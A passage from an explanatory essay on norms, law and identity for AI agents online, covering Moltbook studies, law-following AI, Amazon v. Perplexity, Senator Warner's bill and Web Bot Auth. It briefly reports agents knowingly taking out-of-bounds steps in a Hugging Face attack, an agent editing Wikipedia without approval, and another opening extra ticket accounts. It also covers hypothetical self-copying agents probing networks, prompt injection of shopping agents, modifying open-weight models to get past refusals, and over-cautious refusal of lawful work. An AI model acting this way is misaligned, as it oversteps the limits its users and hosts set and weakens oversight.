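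*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected a month of activity by 148,000 agents. It grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and gave a language model ten typical posts from each group. The model judged whether each group showed a clear norm, and found at least one that did in 130 communities, or 69%.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a recurring kind of post may be only a habit or a template. The researchers checked the judge against posts from mbc-20, a scheme for minting and trading tokens in which every post contains the same snippet of code. The judge recognised those posts almost perfectly, which shows only that it can spot a repeated format. *Behavior is Not Enough* criticises studies that treat similar behaviour as proof of a norm, since different social processes can produce the same pattern.

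The reaction to mbc-20 is better evidence. On 9 February, its posts made up 96% of all posts on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in communities about other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints, some about "mint spam". Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the scheme without receiving any of its posts. Disapproval is part of what makes a norm, but the study doesn't show that the complaints made any agent stop.

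*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) studied posts that tell other agents to do something, which made up 18.4% of the sample, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). Risky instructions were more likely than others to draw warnings or objections in reply. Again, the researchers had no logs of what the agents did next. *Got a Secret?*, which reviews several Moltbook studies, calls this kind of enforcement inconsistent and reports that agents adapt very little to one another. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on SOUL.md, a file that sets its personality, and much less on social feedback. Editing that file would therefore probably change a Moltbook agent's behaviour more than posting a complaint would.

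The underlying model also seems to matter a great deal. *Emergence World* (2026) put agents running on different models into one simulated society with explicit rules. Two agents running on Google's Gemini committed 216 of the 237 violations, while two running on Claude committed three in 8,168 actions. Claude agents had committed none when they lived only with each other, and the Gemini agents' violation rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2% when they lived with agents running on other models. Both changes suggest that neighbours had some influence, but it was small compared with the gap between the models. With two agents per model, the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

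### Law-following AI

If an agent's model and configuration largely determine whether it follows rules, developers could build compliance into the agent. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should rigorously comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Such an agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. They want to prevent what they call AI henchmen, agents that will break the law for whoever controls them. A corrupt official today needs willing staff, some of whom refuse, and perfectly obedient software would remove that obstacle.

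Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. They also propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, as the law already does with companies.

The main objection is that laws are often vague and sometimes conflict. A duty to take "reasonable care" has no exact boundary, many crimes depend on intent, and an agent on an international website may be subject to several countries' laws. A cautious agent might refuse a lot of lawful work, while a permissive one could search for whichever interpretation of the law lets it finish the job.

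One reply is that people live under the same vague laws and mostly manage. They avoid what is clearly illegal and seek advice when they are unsure, and an agent could do the same. The proposal also concentrates on high-stakes settings and core laws, where many violations are easy to recognise. This approach works well when an agent is about to break into a company's servers, but less well for the ticket limit, where the agent may need to stop and ask.

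Motivation may be a bigger difficulty than vagueness. The Hugging Face attack showed that an agent can recognise that a step is out of bounds and take it anyway. A law-following agent needs training that makes it stop when it recognises this, and somebody has to test whether the training still works under pressure. A perfectly law-abiding agent could still have done most of what TomWikiAssist did, because Wikipedia's approval process is a community rule rather than a law.

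### Finding and applying a community's norms

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, works on agents that could handle such local rules. She uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to recognise which norms a community upholds and follow them. Developers can't list every community's norms in advance, so an agent has to learn many of them while it is operating.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) studies how a newcomer might tell whether a group takes its rules seriously. Important violations such as theft may be too rare to provide much evidence. If the group also has trivial rules, such as a dress code, the newcomer can see every day whether people react when someone breaks them. In the paper's model, these "silly rules" made a group's norms more robust and helped the group adapt when its members' confidence in enforcement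 was shaken. An agent new to a forum could likewise learn how seriously the forum takes its rules from how moderators treat a badly formatted title.

*NormGym* (2026) tests this ability with 50 norms invented for simulated communities, covering where agents may go, how they must act, how they coordinate and who gets a scarce resource. Because the norms are invented, an agent is less likely to succeed by recalling familiar ones from its training data. It has to infer the rules from what others do and what the community punishes. Sanctions show directly what the community forbids, while compliant behaviour only narrows down the possibilities.

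Some models already apply a host's norms outside such tests. A volunteer editor quoted in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* says Claude has sometimes declined to write a Wikipedia article because that would break Wikipedia's policies. The editor adds that people can get past such refusals by modifying open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

The usual objection is that it is unclear whose norms an agent should learn. A community may tolerate fraud or bully outsiders, and an agent that learned its norms would do the same. The majority can also be a poor guide. An agent that learned Moltbook's norms by counting posts on 9 February would have concluded that everyone should post token code. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that people must set agents' objectives and lead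 the auditing, because adding more automated controllers leaves less room for human decisions. Much the same concern applies to an agent that takes its norms from other agents.

In *Normative Modules* (2024), Sarkar, Hadfield and colleagues designed agents that learn which of several rule-giving institutions a group treats as authoritative, and ignore the others. On Wikipedia, such an agent would follow the community's policies and its administrators' decisions even if many accounts were breaking the rules. The law could also limit which norms the agent accepts from any community, so that a forum of fraudsters couldn't teach it to commit fraud.

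This reply works best where a host or community has recognised authority. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that deal with one another across the open internet through improvised channels, with no shared norms and no way to settle disputes. Two agents negotiating by email on behalf of strangers may be in that position, with no common rules to learn beyond the law.

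## Who may send an agent, and who may refuse it

An online shop may not want agents at all, even if they follow its rules. Amazon's conditions of use restrict access by agents, which they define as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. A customer who wants an agent to compare products may think this is none of Amazon's business, but Amazon owns the shop and the customer only has permission to shop there.

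Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) mostly side with the customer in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. Matthew Boulos is from the AI company Imbue, and the group also includes Noam Kolt, whose doubts about incentives for agents came up earlier. They argue that hosts block agents, often secretly, under laws and terms of service meant for an older kind of bot. Those bots mostly copied data for whichever company ran them, at a scale no person could match. An agent can instead do one person's errands, within the limits that already apply to that person.

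### Three principles

They propose three principles, starting with **delegation**. Someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authenticated agent, and a host needs a good reason to block the agent.

**Transparency** should apply to both hosts and agents. Hosts should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and their principals. But where people can read a page anonymously, an agent should be able to prove that someone authorised it without revealing who.

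**Proportional restriction** limits the reasons a host can give for restricting agents. A restriction must address a concrete risk, with evidence about the kind of agent concerned, which can come from past incidents or from safety tests that show a credible way for harm to happen. The restriction must also help with the stated problem, be the mildest measure that works, and do more good than harm. For example, if agents strain a shop's servers, the shop could cap each agent's requests per minute, so it couldn't justify a total ban on those grounds.

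Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy as grounds for restrictions, but reject locking in customers' data, protecting a host's competitive position, and speculation about what might go wrong.

### The argument for delegation

The case for the delegation principle has four premises:

1. The user is entitled to use the service.
2. A person who exercises an entitlement through an authorised delegate isn't claiming a new one. When a relative makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, overruling the relative overrules the patient.
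3. An AI agent is such a delegate if it stays within the user's instructions and the limits that bind the user.
4. Hosts have a reason to stop people lending their access to other people, who might otherwise have paid for their own. An AI agent would never have been a customer.

A host that blocks the agent therefore blocks the user.

The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because the patient has no say without the relative, whereas a shopper without an agent can still open the website. The comparison fits better when a disability makes the site hard to use. Pattison and colleagues also compare an agent to a web browser, arguing that a site shouldn't turn people away for using the wrong browser. But an agent, unlike a browser, chooses which product to buy.

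The premise about lost customers also leaves out the operator. The agent gains nothing from a visit, but a company that runs agents for a million shoppers could learn a lot about what people buy and at what price. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent exceeds its authority if it collects training data on the side. That doesn't settle the matter if the user has agreed to the collection, perhaps by accepting terms without reading them.

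The largest gap is between being entitled to use a service and being entitled to use it through somebody else. Some entitlements are personal. The clearest example is an exam, which an enrolled student may sit but may not send a friend to sit. The university refuses the friend because it wants to know what the student can do, not because the friend would otherwise have paid an exam fee. Answers from a friend or an AI agent don't show what the student can do. Pattison and colleagues can accept this, because their agents must obey the limits that bind their users, and students have to do their own work. But it shows that their explanation of why hosts refuse human stand-ins is incomplete.

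Whether an agent is acceptable on a dating site depends on its task. Searching profiles for non-smokers within ten miles has little effect on anyone else, but writing messages changes what the other person receives, since they believe they are getting to know somebody. Declaring the agent would let them decide whether to continue. Pattison and colleagues would also let hosts exclude agents from some spaces meant for people, such as support groups, but only as exceptions that need a concrete justification. A dating site could probably justify banning agents from conversations more easily than banning them from searching.

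Sending an agent to wait in a ticket queue is harmless when one person does it, but it can matter when everyone does. Suppose 10,000 fans want one of 1,000 seats, but only 1,500 are willing to wait online for two hours. Each of those 1,500 has a two in three chance of a seat. If agents do the waiting, all 10,000 fans join, and the chance falls to one in ten. No single agent has done anything its user couldn't do, but the queue no longer favours the keenest fans. The few people who still wait in person spend two hours for the same one in ten chance as everyone else. The site could instead hold a lottery with one entry per verified customer, which would be milder than banning agents and perhaps fairer than the old queue.

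Pages funded by advertising are a harder case. A newspaper can offer an article free because some of its readers see the adverts. If an agent reads the article and gives its user a two-sentence summary, the newspaper pays to serve the page and nobody sees an advert. Pattison and colleagues reply that using an ad blocker is legal, and that using an agent is equivalent. This shows that the reader has done nothing illegal, but it doesn't establish a right to enter, because websites can also turn away readers who use ad blockers.

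They say protecting advertising income "may" turn out to be an illegitimate reason for blocking agents, but they would allow restrictions based on cost if that income collapsed before anything replaced it. They hope agents will make small payments to publishers, because an agent can judge whether an article is worth its fee so the reader doesn't have to. Some publishers already license their work to AI companies.

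### The hosts' case

Hosts have practical reasons to want control. Some hosts told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times the traffic of a human visitor. Pattison and colleagues reply that crawlers gathering training data cause most of the load. They cite Cloudflare data in which these crawlers produced up to 32 times the traffic of user-directed agents in 2025. Their principles wouldn't protect those crawlers and would still let a host limit agents that overloaded it.

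Hosts also worry that if they let agents in, fraudsters and scrapers will pose as agents acting for real users. A host may block any visitor that doesn't identify itself properly, but this protects hosts only if they can check the identification, and most currently have no reliable way to do so.

Security is a more serious problem for the delegation principle. Prompt injection might redirect an agent that is signed in to a shop and can reach the user's saved cards and addresses. Pattison and colleagues want agents to carry authenticated credentials and stay within their delegated authority, but they admit that many dangers remain unsolved. A credential shows who sent the agent, but not whether the agent is still following that person's instructions. A shop could therefore reasonably ask the user to confirm a change of delivery address, even when the shop knows whose agent is making it.

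Large platforms also argue that they own their servers and shouldn't have to help rivals. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of competition law in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which Pattison and colleagues read as a general rule that companies have no duty to aid competitors. Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law, and that the law has long tolerated other software on the user's side, such as screen readers. They also find the platforms' complaints about lost advertising hollow, since publishers have accused the same platforms of republishing publishers' content and taking the revenue.

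The principles are much harder for small hosts to meet than for large ones. Amazon can pay for audits and safety tests to show that a kind of agent is risky, but a volunteer-run forum can't. Pattison and colleagues say that Wikipedia's block of TomWikiAssist, the agent that wrote articles without approval, fits their principles. But Wikipedia's editors had spent time on the problem before the block, and a smaller site might not have had anyone available to do that.

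### American law before agents

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond their authorisation. A company that has lost at least $5,000 within a year can also sue under the CFAA. Three earlier cases shaped how courts apply the law to websites.

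In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had entered Facebook accounts with the users' consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even when users have voluntarily shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. A third party that keeps entering the accounts after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the law. The ruling is nearly the opposite of the delegation principle, because it lets the host overrule the user.

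*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who searched a database for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court decided that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, so misusing information they can properly reach isn't enough. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* applies this to shopping agents. Once a customer has logged in, the agent has no barrier to get around. But Van Buren had his own permission to use the system, and Amazon says Perplexity had none.

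In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company copied profiles that anyone could view without logging in. The Ninth Circuit concluded that this probably wasn't access "without authorization". LinkedIn could still rely on its terms of service, and a district court later found that hiQ had broken them. The case protects an agent that reads public pages much better than one that buys things inside a customer's account.

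### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released Comet, which has a built-in agent called the Assistant, Amazon had told the company to keep its AI products out of Amazon's store. The Assistant entered anyway, without a user-agent string that would have shown Amazon when a customer was using it. After trying technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

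In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She thought the agent's lack of permission from Amazon was probably enough to break both laws, even though customers had given theirs. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes that the ruling concerned agents entering user accounts on a site that prohibits such agents. The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

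The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon in the case. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported Perplexity.

On 4 August, a panel of three judges cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the judges understood the technology. The Comet browser runs on the customer's own computer. Its Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with the next step. The browser then carries out that step, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

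Amazon argued that Perplexity was still choosing the steps inside customers' accounts. The panel decided that the customer accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had not accessed it by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The Assistant couldn't have broken the law either, because the CFAA applies to people and companies, and the panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

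The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA has the same meaning in criminal and civil cases. If Perplexity had broken it, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it, and they doubted that Congress intended this. The judges reached the same result under the California law.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) reports that the judges found little proof of the alleged security risks and thought customers who had a worse shopping experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. The judges also thought an injunction would limit consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

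On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as Yona reports for the legal website FindLaw. Even if the ruling stands, Perplexity hasn't won the lawsuit. The panel ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on these claims, and it returned the case to the lower court.

Treating the customer as the one who entered is reasonable when the customer asks for a particular kettle and watches the agent buy it. Perplexity is then a bit like a friend telling a shopper over the phone which aisle to try. But the comparison becomes weaker as the customer does less, and here Perplexity's servers chose each click.

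### How far the ruling reaches

The panel wrote that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, according to passages quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). It ruled only on "access" under the anti-hacking laws, for this Assistant on Amazon's site, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the decision.

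Even when a customer gives two agents the same instruction, the computer each browser runs on could determine whether the agent's operator is safe from a hacking claim. With cloud agents such as ChatGPT Agent and Muse, the operator's machines do contact the shop directly. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such connections. A court might still decide that the customer is the one using the cloud browser, but the panel's reasoning about Comet would not be enough to reach that result.

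This ruling gives operators an awkward incentive to run agents in the user's own browser. Those agents now have the clearest protection under the CFAA, but they are also the hardest for a host to distinguish from the customer.

*Power Ventures* also remains good law. The panel distinguished it partly because that decision was mostly about authorisation, whereas this case was about access. The judges found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon, so they did not have to decide whether a customer's permission could override Amazon's refusal. A company that logs in to customers' accounts from its own servers may therefore still have to stop when the host tells it to.

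The panel observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on directions from the user and Perplexity's servers, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A more autonomous agent would raise a different problem. If a user tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked and then forgets about it, the agent might find a new shop six months later, open an account and order rice. The user has never heard of the shop, so it would be odd to say that they intentionally accessed its computers. The agent isn't a person under the CFAA, and the operator may never have connected to the shop. A court would have to read "intentionally" broadly enough to cover the user, find that the operator controlled the agent closely enough to be liable, or conclude that nobody had violated the CFAA.

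The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much an operator does. He cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that brokers used to grab concert tickets. As he understands it, the brokers ran the software, but RMG passed their requests through many network addresses to help them avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. An operator that does similar things for its agents might become the legally relevant actor, although Goldman says the point at which this happens is undefined and currently invisible.

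The ruling is also less useful when there is no separate user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI couldn't have said that a customer had sent them.

In July, less than three weeks before the decision, Pattison and colleagues wrote that courts were moving towards requiring an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform, as in the March injunction. The Ninth Circuit removed that obstacle for agents like Comet, but it did not adopt their delegation principle. Amazon may no longer be able to call the Assistant's visits hacking, but it doesn't have to let the Assistant in.

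Their principles would not clearly have favoured Perplexity either. The Assistant didn't identify itself, so Amazon could have refused it under the transparency principle. If Perplexity had then agreed to identify it, Amazon could have kept it out only with evidence of a concrete risk.

### What a host can still do

Contract is the most obvious remaining tool. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If those terms forbid the agent, Amazon could close the customer's account or sue for breach. A lawsuit over a single purchase would rarely be worth the cost, so closing accounts seems the more realistic threat. Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, has already threatened to ban users who try OpenClaw-style automated access.

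Relying on contract moves the risk from the operator to the customer, who may not know what the terms say about agents. Goldman worries that people could face legal trouble for ordinary browsing if every site set its own conditions. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a host that has made its wishes clear. Showing the rule when an agent is likely to appear would be fairer than leaving it in a long document, though the host must first notice the agent.

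Hosts can also sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with somebody's property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a company from crawling eBay for auction listings. The crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected a trespass claim over mass emails to tens of thousands of Intel employees, because the emails had neither damaged nor impaired the company's computers. One shopper's agent opens far fewer pages than the eBay crawler did. A host would have a better chance against an operator if it could prove that the operator's agents had together slowed its site.

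Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that the panel left open. Amazon might argue that Perplexity interfered with its customer contracts or broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rules against getting around technical protections. The panel's reasoning about access would not settle either claim.

Hosts also remain free to use technical barriers. A shop can require a human check at checkout, limit how fast an account may act, or refuse visitors that declare themselves to be agents. Signing requests makes an operator easy to recognise and refuse, so an operator that expects a ban has little reason to sign unless hosts offer declared agents something in return.

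### Senator Warner's bill

Pattison and colleagues think the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act against some secret blocking. A platform that sold subscriptions while quietly degrading customers' agents might be misleading those customers. But courts have recently struck down major FTC rules, so the authors doubt that the agency alone could create a general right to use agents, and they would prefer legislation.

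Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. It is pending before the Senate commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the draft covered social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services with more than 50 million monthly US users. That threshold would exempt volunteer-run forums and probably many ticket sites.

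Users could appoint agents to shop, post and manage their accounts on a covered platform "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to provide an interface for those agents and could not favour its own agents. It could refuse access in appropriate cases, but would have to report refusals to the FTC, which could review them. This would in effect make the delegation principle a legal right and require large platforms to justify their restrictions.

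Companies that provide agents would have to register with the FTC and certify that they meet duties that users cannot waive. They would have to follow instructions, avoid self-dealing, keep auditable records and protect users' data, which they couldn't use for advertising or profiling. The FTC could remove a company from the register. A federal standards agency would identify or develop ways to verify agents and the limits of their authority.

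These duties address several of the hosts' complaints, and a platform would learn far more from a dedicated interface than it does from a disguised browser. But the bill has no rule for when an agent's promise binds its user, or for who pays when an authenticated agent makes an expensive mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that compulsory access might give attackers more ways in.

The bill also does not deal with agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does. It assumes consumers get their agents from companies, which can register and accept duties. A person who runs an open-source agent on a laptop may have no such company, so they might have to register themselves or keep relying on the browser and the host's terms.

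## Identifying an agent

Senator Warner's bill would make companies register as agent providers, and Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves. Both proposals need identifiers, labels that each refer to one particular thing. An aircraft is easy to label because it has a single body to paint a tail number on. But anyone with an agent's files can copy it, merge it with another agent or switch it to a different model, so it is less obvious what its label should refer to.

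### Model, system, instance or operator

An identifier could attach to a model, a configured system, an instance, or an operator. A model is the trained AI itself, which millions of agents may share. A configured system is a model plus the software around it, such as ChatGPT running on a particular version of GPT. An instance is one running copy with its own user and history.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full proposal, which was to give each instance of an AI system its own ID. Two instances of one system can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. Each ID would contain an identifier, with one part for the system and another for the instance. It would also contain attributes that help others decide how to deal with the agent, such as safety test results or past incidents.

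Suppose a café owner's agent has bought her supplies for six months. She copies it so that one copy can handle coffee and the other furniture. Chan and colleagues would give each copy its own identifier, linked to the original agent. The link would matter if a supplier's website had planted instructions in the agent's memory before she copied it, since both copies would have inherited them. If she later merged the copies, the merged agent would get a new identifier linked to both, because the two copies could keep running.

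Moving the agent to a new model is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of the identifier. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats an authorised move as the same agent continuing. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for long-lived identities, also keeps one identity but does not claim that the agent still behaves the same way. This last approach seems sensible, because the café's suppliers need to know that last week's order still stands, but six months of good conduct on the old model is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on the new one.

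| Identifier attaches to | After copying | After a merger | After a change of model | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same for both copies | Same if both agents used one model | Changes | Finding every agent that shares a flaw |
| Configured system | Same for both copies | New | Changes | Looking up safety tests |
| Instance | Different, with a link to the original | New, with links to both | System part changes | Stopping one agent or investigating one incident |
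| Operator | Same if one operator runs both | Same if one operator runs both | Same | Complaining, or blocking all of an operator's agents |

Instance identifiers work only if somebody notices that a new instance exists. An operator can issue one whenever a user starts a new chat, but it can't see someone copying files on a private server. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* points out that both copies then have the same identifier. If the café's agent could spend £500 a month, there are now two agents that can each spend £500 under the same name. The owner could prevent this with a lease, which is a temporary grant of authority that only one copy can hold at a time. Alternatively, the owner could let both copies act but make them share the budget. Users can also deliberately break the link between instances by pasting the history of an agent with a bad record into a new instance, which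 starts with a clean record.

Even perfect instance labels may not show how many actors there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheaper agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI calls about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network, and the cheaper agents no longer exist.

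Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out AI actors with stable goals of their own. They argue that the law needs both, because people can't fully control their agents, and a penalty deters an agent only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could act only through its own digital certificate, so every action would be traceable to its owners. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to achieve anything, so they would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed A-corps to run out of money and the survivors to act like single agents that respond to fines.

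This might work for agents that run a business for years. It is much less convincing for agents that exist for a few days to finish one task. The agents in the Hugging Face breach, for example, had no money to lose. A host that wants to send somebody a complaint or a bill needs only thin identity.

### Disclosure, authentication and certification

Disclosure means telling people they are dealing with an AI. Authentication means proving that a claimed identifier is genuine, which usually shows who runs the agent. Certification means having a third party vouch for some property of the agent, such as its resistance to prompt injection.

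An agent can have one of these without the others. TomWikiAssist told Wikipedia's editors that it was an AI agent, but they could not confirm who operated it. An operator could also prove that an agent belongs to it even if no one has tested whether the agent is safe.

Chan and colleagues give an example of certification. Before sending sensitive information to a stranger's agent, a user wants to know that nobody has hijacked it. An auditor checks the agent's history for planted instructions and adds a certificate to its ID. The certificate must be tied to the agent's identifier, because otherwise a different agent could present it. The auditor reads the agent's whole history, which may contain its user's private information. The certificate may also soon be out of date, since the agent could read a malicious page a minute after the check.

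Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of AI systems designed to interact directly with people must ensure that those people are clearly told they are dealing with an AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. A provider is roughly the firm that puts the system on the market. The duty does not apply where a reasonably attentive person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI.

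This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act that summer, deferred only part of Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Under the main deferral, described in Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, systems already on the market have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

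The duty protects people more than hosts. If an agent emails a man about his second-hand sofa, he should learn that he is negotiating with an AI. If it buys a new sofa through an automated checkout, there may be nobody to inform. It is less clear whether an agent that posts in a forum interacts "directly" with everyone who reads the post. The duty also doesn't require the agent to name its operator, so the man wouldn't know whom to contact if the buyer disappeared.

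Most agents had no documented disclosure of this kind before the duty applied. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents it covered, although some may have disclosed their nature anyway.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Hosts need something they can check automatically, and the leading proposal is Web Bot Auth. Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) explain how it works in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

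The method uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. Suppose an agent run from the domain operator.example visits a ticket site at tickets.example at noon:

1. The operator has already published its public key in a file at a fixed location on operator.example.
2. At 12:00:00, the agent asks the ticket site for a seating plan and adds three extra lines to the request. One gives the operator's address. Another lists what the signature covers, which here is the ticket site's domain and the operator's address. It also states when the signature was made, that it expires at 12:05:00, and which key produced it. The third contains the signature itself, which the agent computes from all of this with the private key.
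3. The ticket site hasn't met this operator before, so it connects securely to operator.example, downloads the file and finds the matching key. It stores the file so that it needn't fetch it for every request.
4. At 12:00:01, the site checks the signature against the public key and confirms that it hasn't expired. If anyone had changed the destination, the operator's address or the expiry time, the check would fail.
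5. The site records the visit under the address of the operator's key file and applies its own policy, such as a limit of ten requests a minute.

The operator and the site need no prior agreement, which is the main advantage over giving each operator a password for each site. The operator can also replace its key without losing its identity, because the site recognises the address, not the key.

### What a valid signature proves

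A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at operator.example signed the covered parts of the request, which may be few. The signature in the example covers the ticket site's domain but not the page or the order, so until 12:05 anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to a different request to the same site.

An agent can prevent most of this by also signing the page address and the type of request. If it orders two tickets, the number is usually in the body of the request. The signature protects the body only if the agent adds and signs a digest, a short code computed from the body. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours but doesn't require a digest. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague feared the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted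 connection that carries it, which should make a copied signature useless on any other connection.

Even a signature that covers everything is no evidence of good conduct. The agent that opened a second account to buy more concert tickets could have signed both registrations correctly. A signature also doesn't show that the user consented, because the protocol doesn't authenticate users or define delegation. An agent can state its purpose in an extra line and sign that too, but the signature proves only that the signer made the statement.

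The site can't even be sure that the visitor is an AI agent. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity. A site with an interface for agents might then fill up with junk that cost its sender almost nothing. Xu and Li suggest asking visitors reading-comprehension questions about freshly generated passages. Eight language models averaged 96.5% on their challenges, using about 1,647 tokens (small chunks of text) each. A script could still forward the question to a language model, pass the test and go back to sending junk.

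Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and publish a key at another one. An operator also can't cancel a stolen key quickly. It can delete the key from the file, but a site that stores the file for a day, as in one of the draft's examples, might accept the key for another day.

Web Bot Auth identifies roughly what Chan and colleagues call the operator. They wanted IDs to withstand three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and using a genuine ID for the wrong instance. Web Bot Auth protects well against the first two but does little to prevent the third, because an operator can sign for all its agents with one key. The ticket site couldn't use such a signature to tell whether two accounts belong to the same customer.

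### Status and adoption

Web Bot Auth isn't yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. The draft by Meunier and Major became an official document of that group on 1 September 2026. The group can still change the draft, which will expire on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

Some companies already use request signatures. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, documentation from a company that sells website-checking tools, reported in August that OpenAI was signing requests and that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, did so by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai were checking signatures for the sites they serve. Lumar still called the method "niche on the open web". According to CHEQ, another vendor, Shopify announced in May that it was signing requests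 from its bots and agents, and Google started signing in June.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* comes closest to measuring how many agents sign their requests. Of the 30 agents it covers, only ChatGPT Agent did, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. The index came out in February 2026, before the announcements from Google and Shopify, so the number has probably risen. Its count of products is also a poor guide to traffic, because most agent visits could carry signatures if the few operators that sign are large.

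A site cannot tell from a missing signature that a request came from an agent, because most people's requests are unsigned too. Identifying agents that do not sign is harder and requires other methods.

### Registries and naming systems

Web Bot Auth lets a site recognise an agent's operator, but the site's owner may also want to know what the agent is for and whom to contact. A registry stores this information under an identifier.

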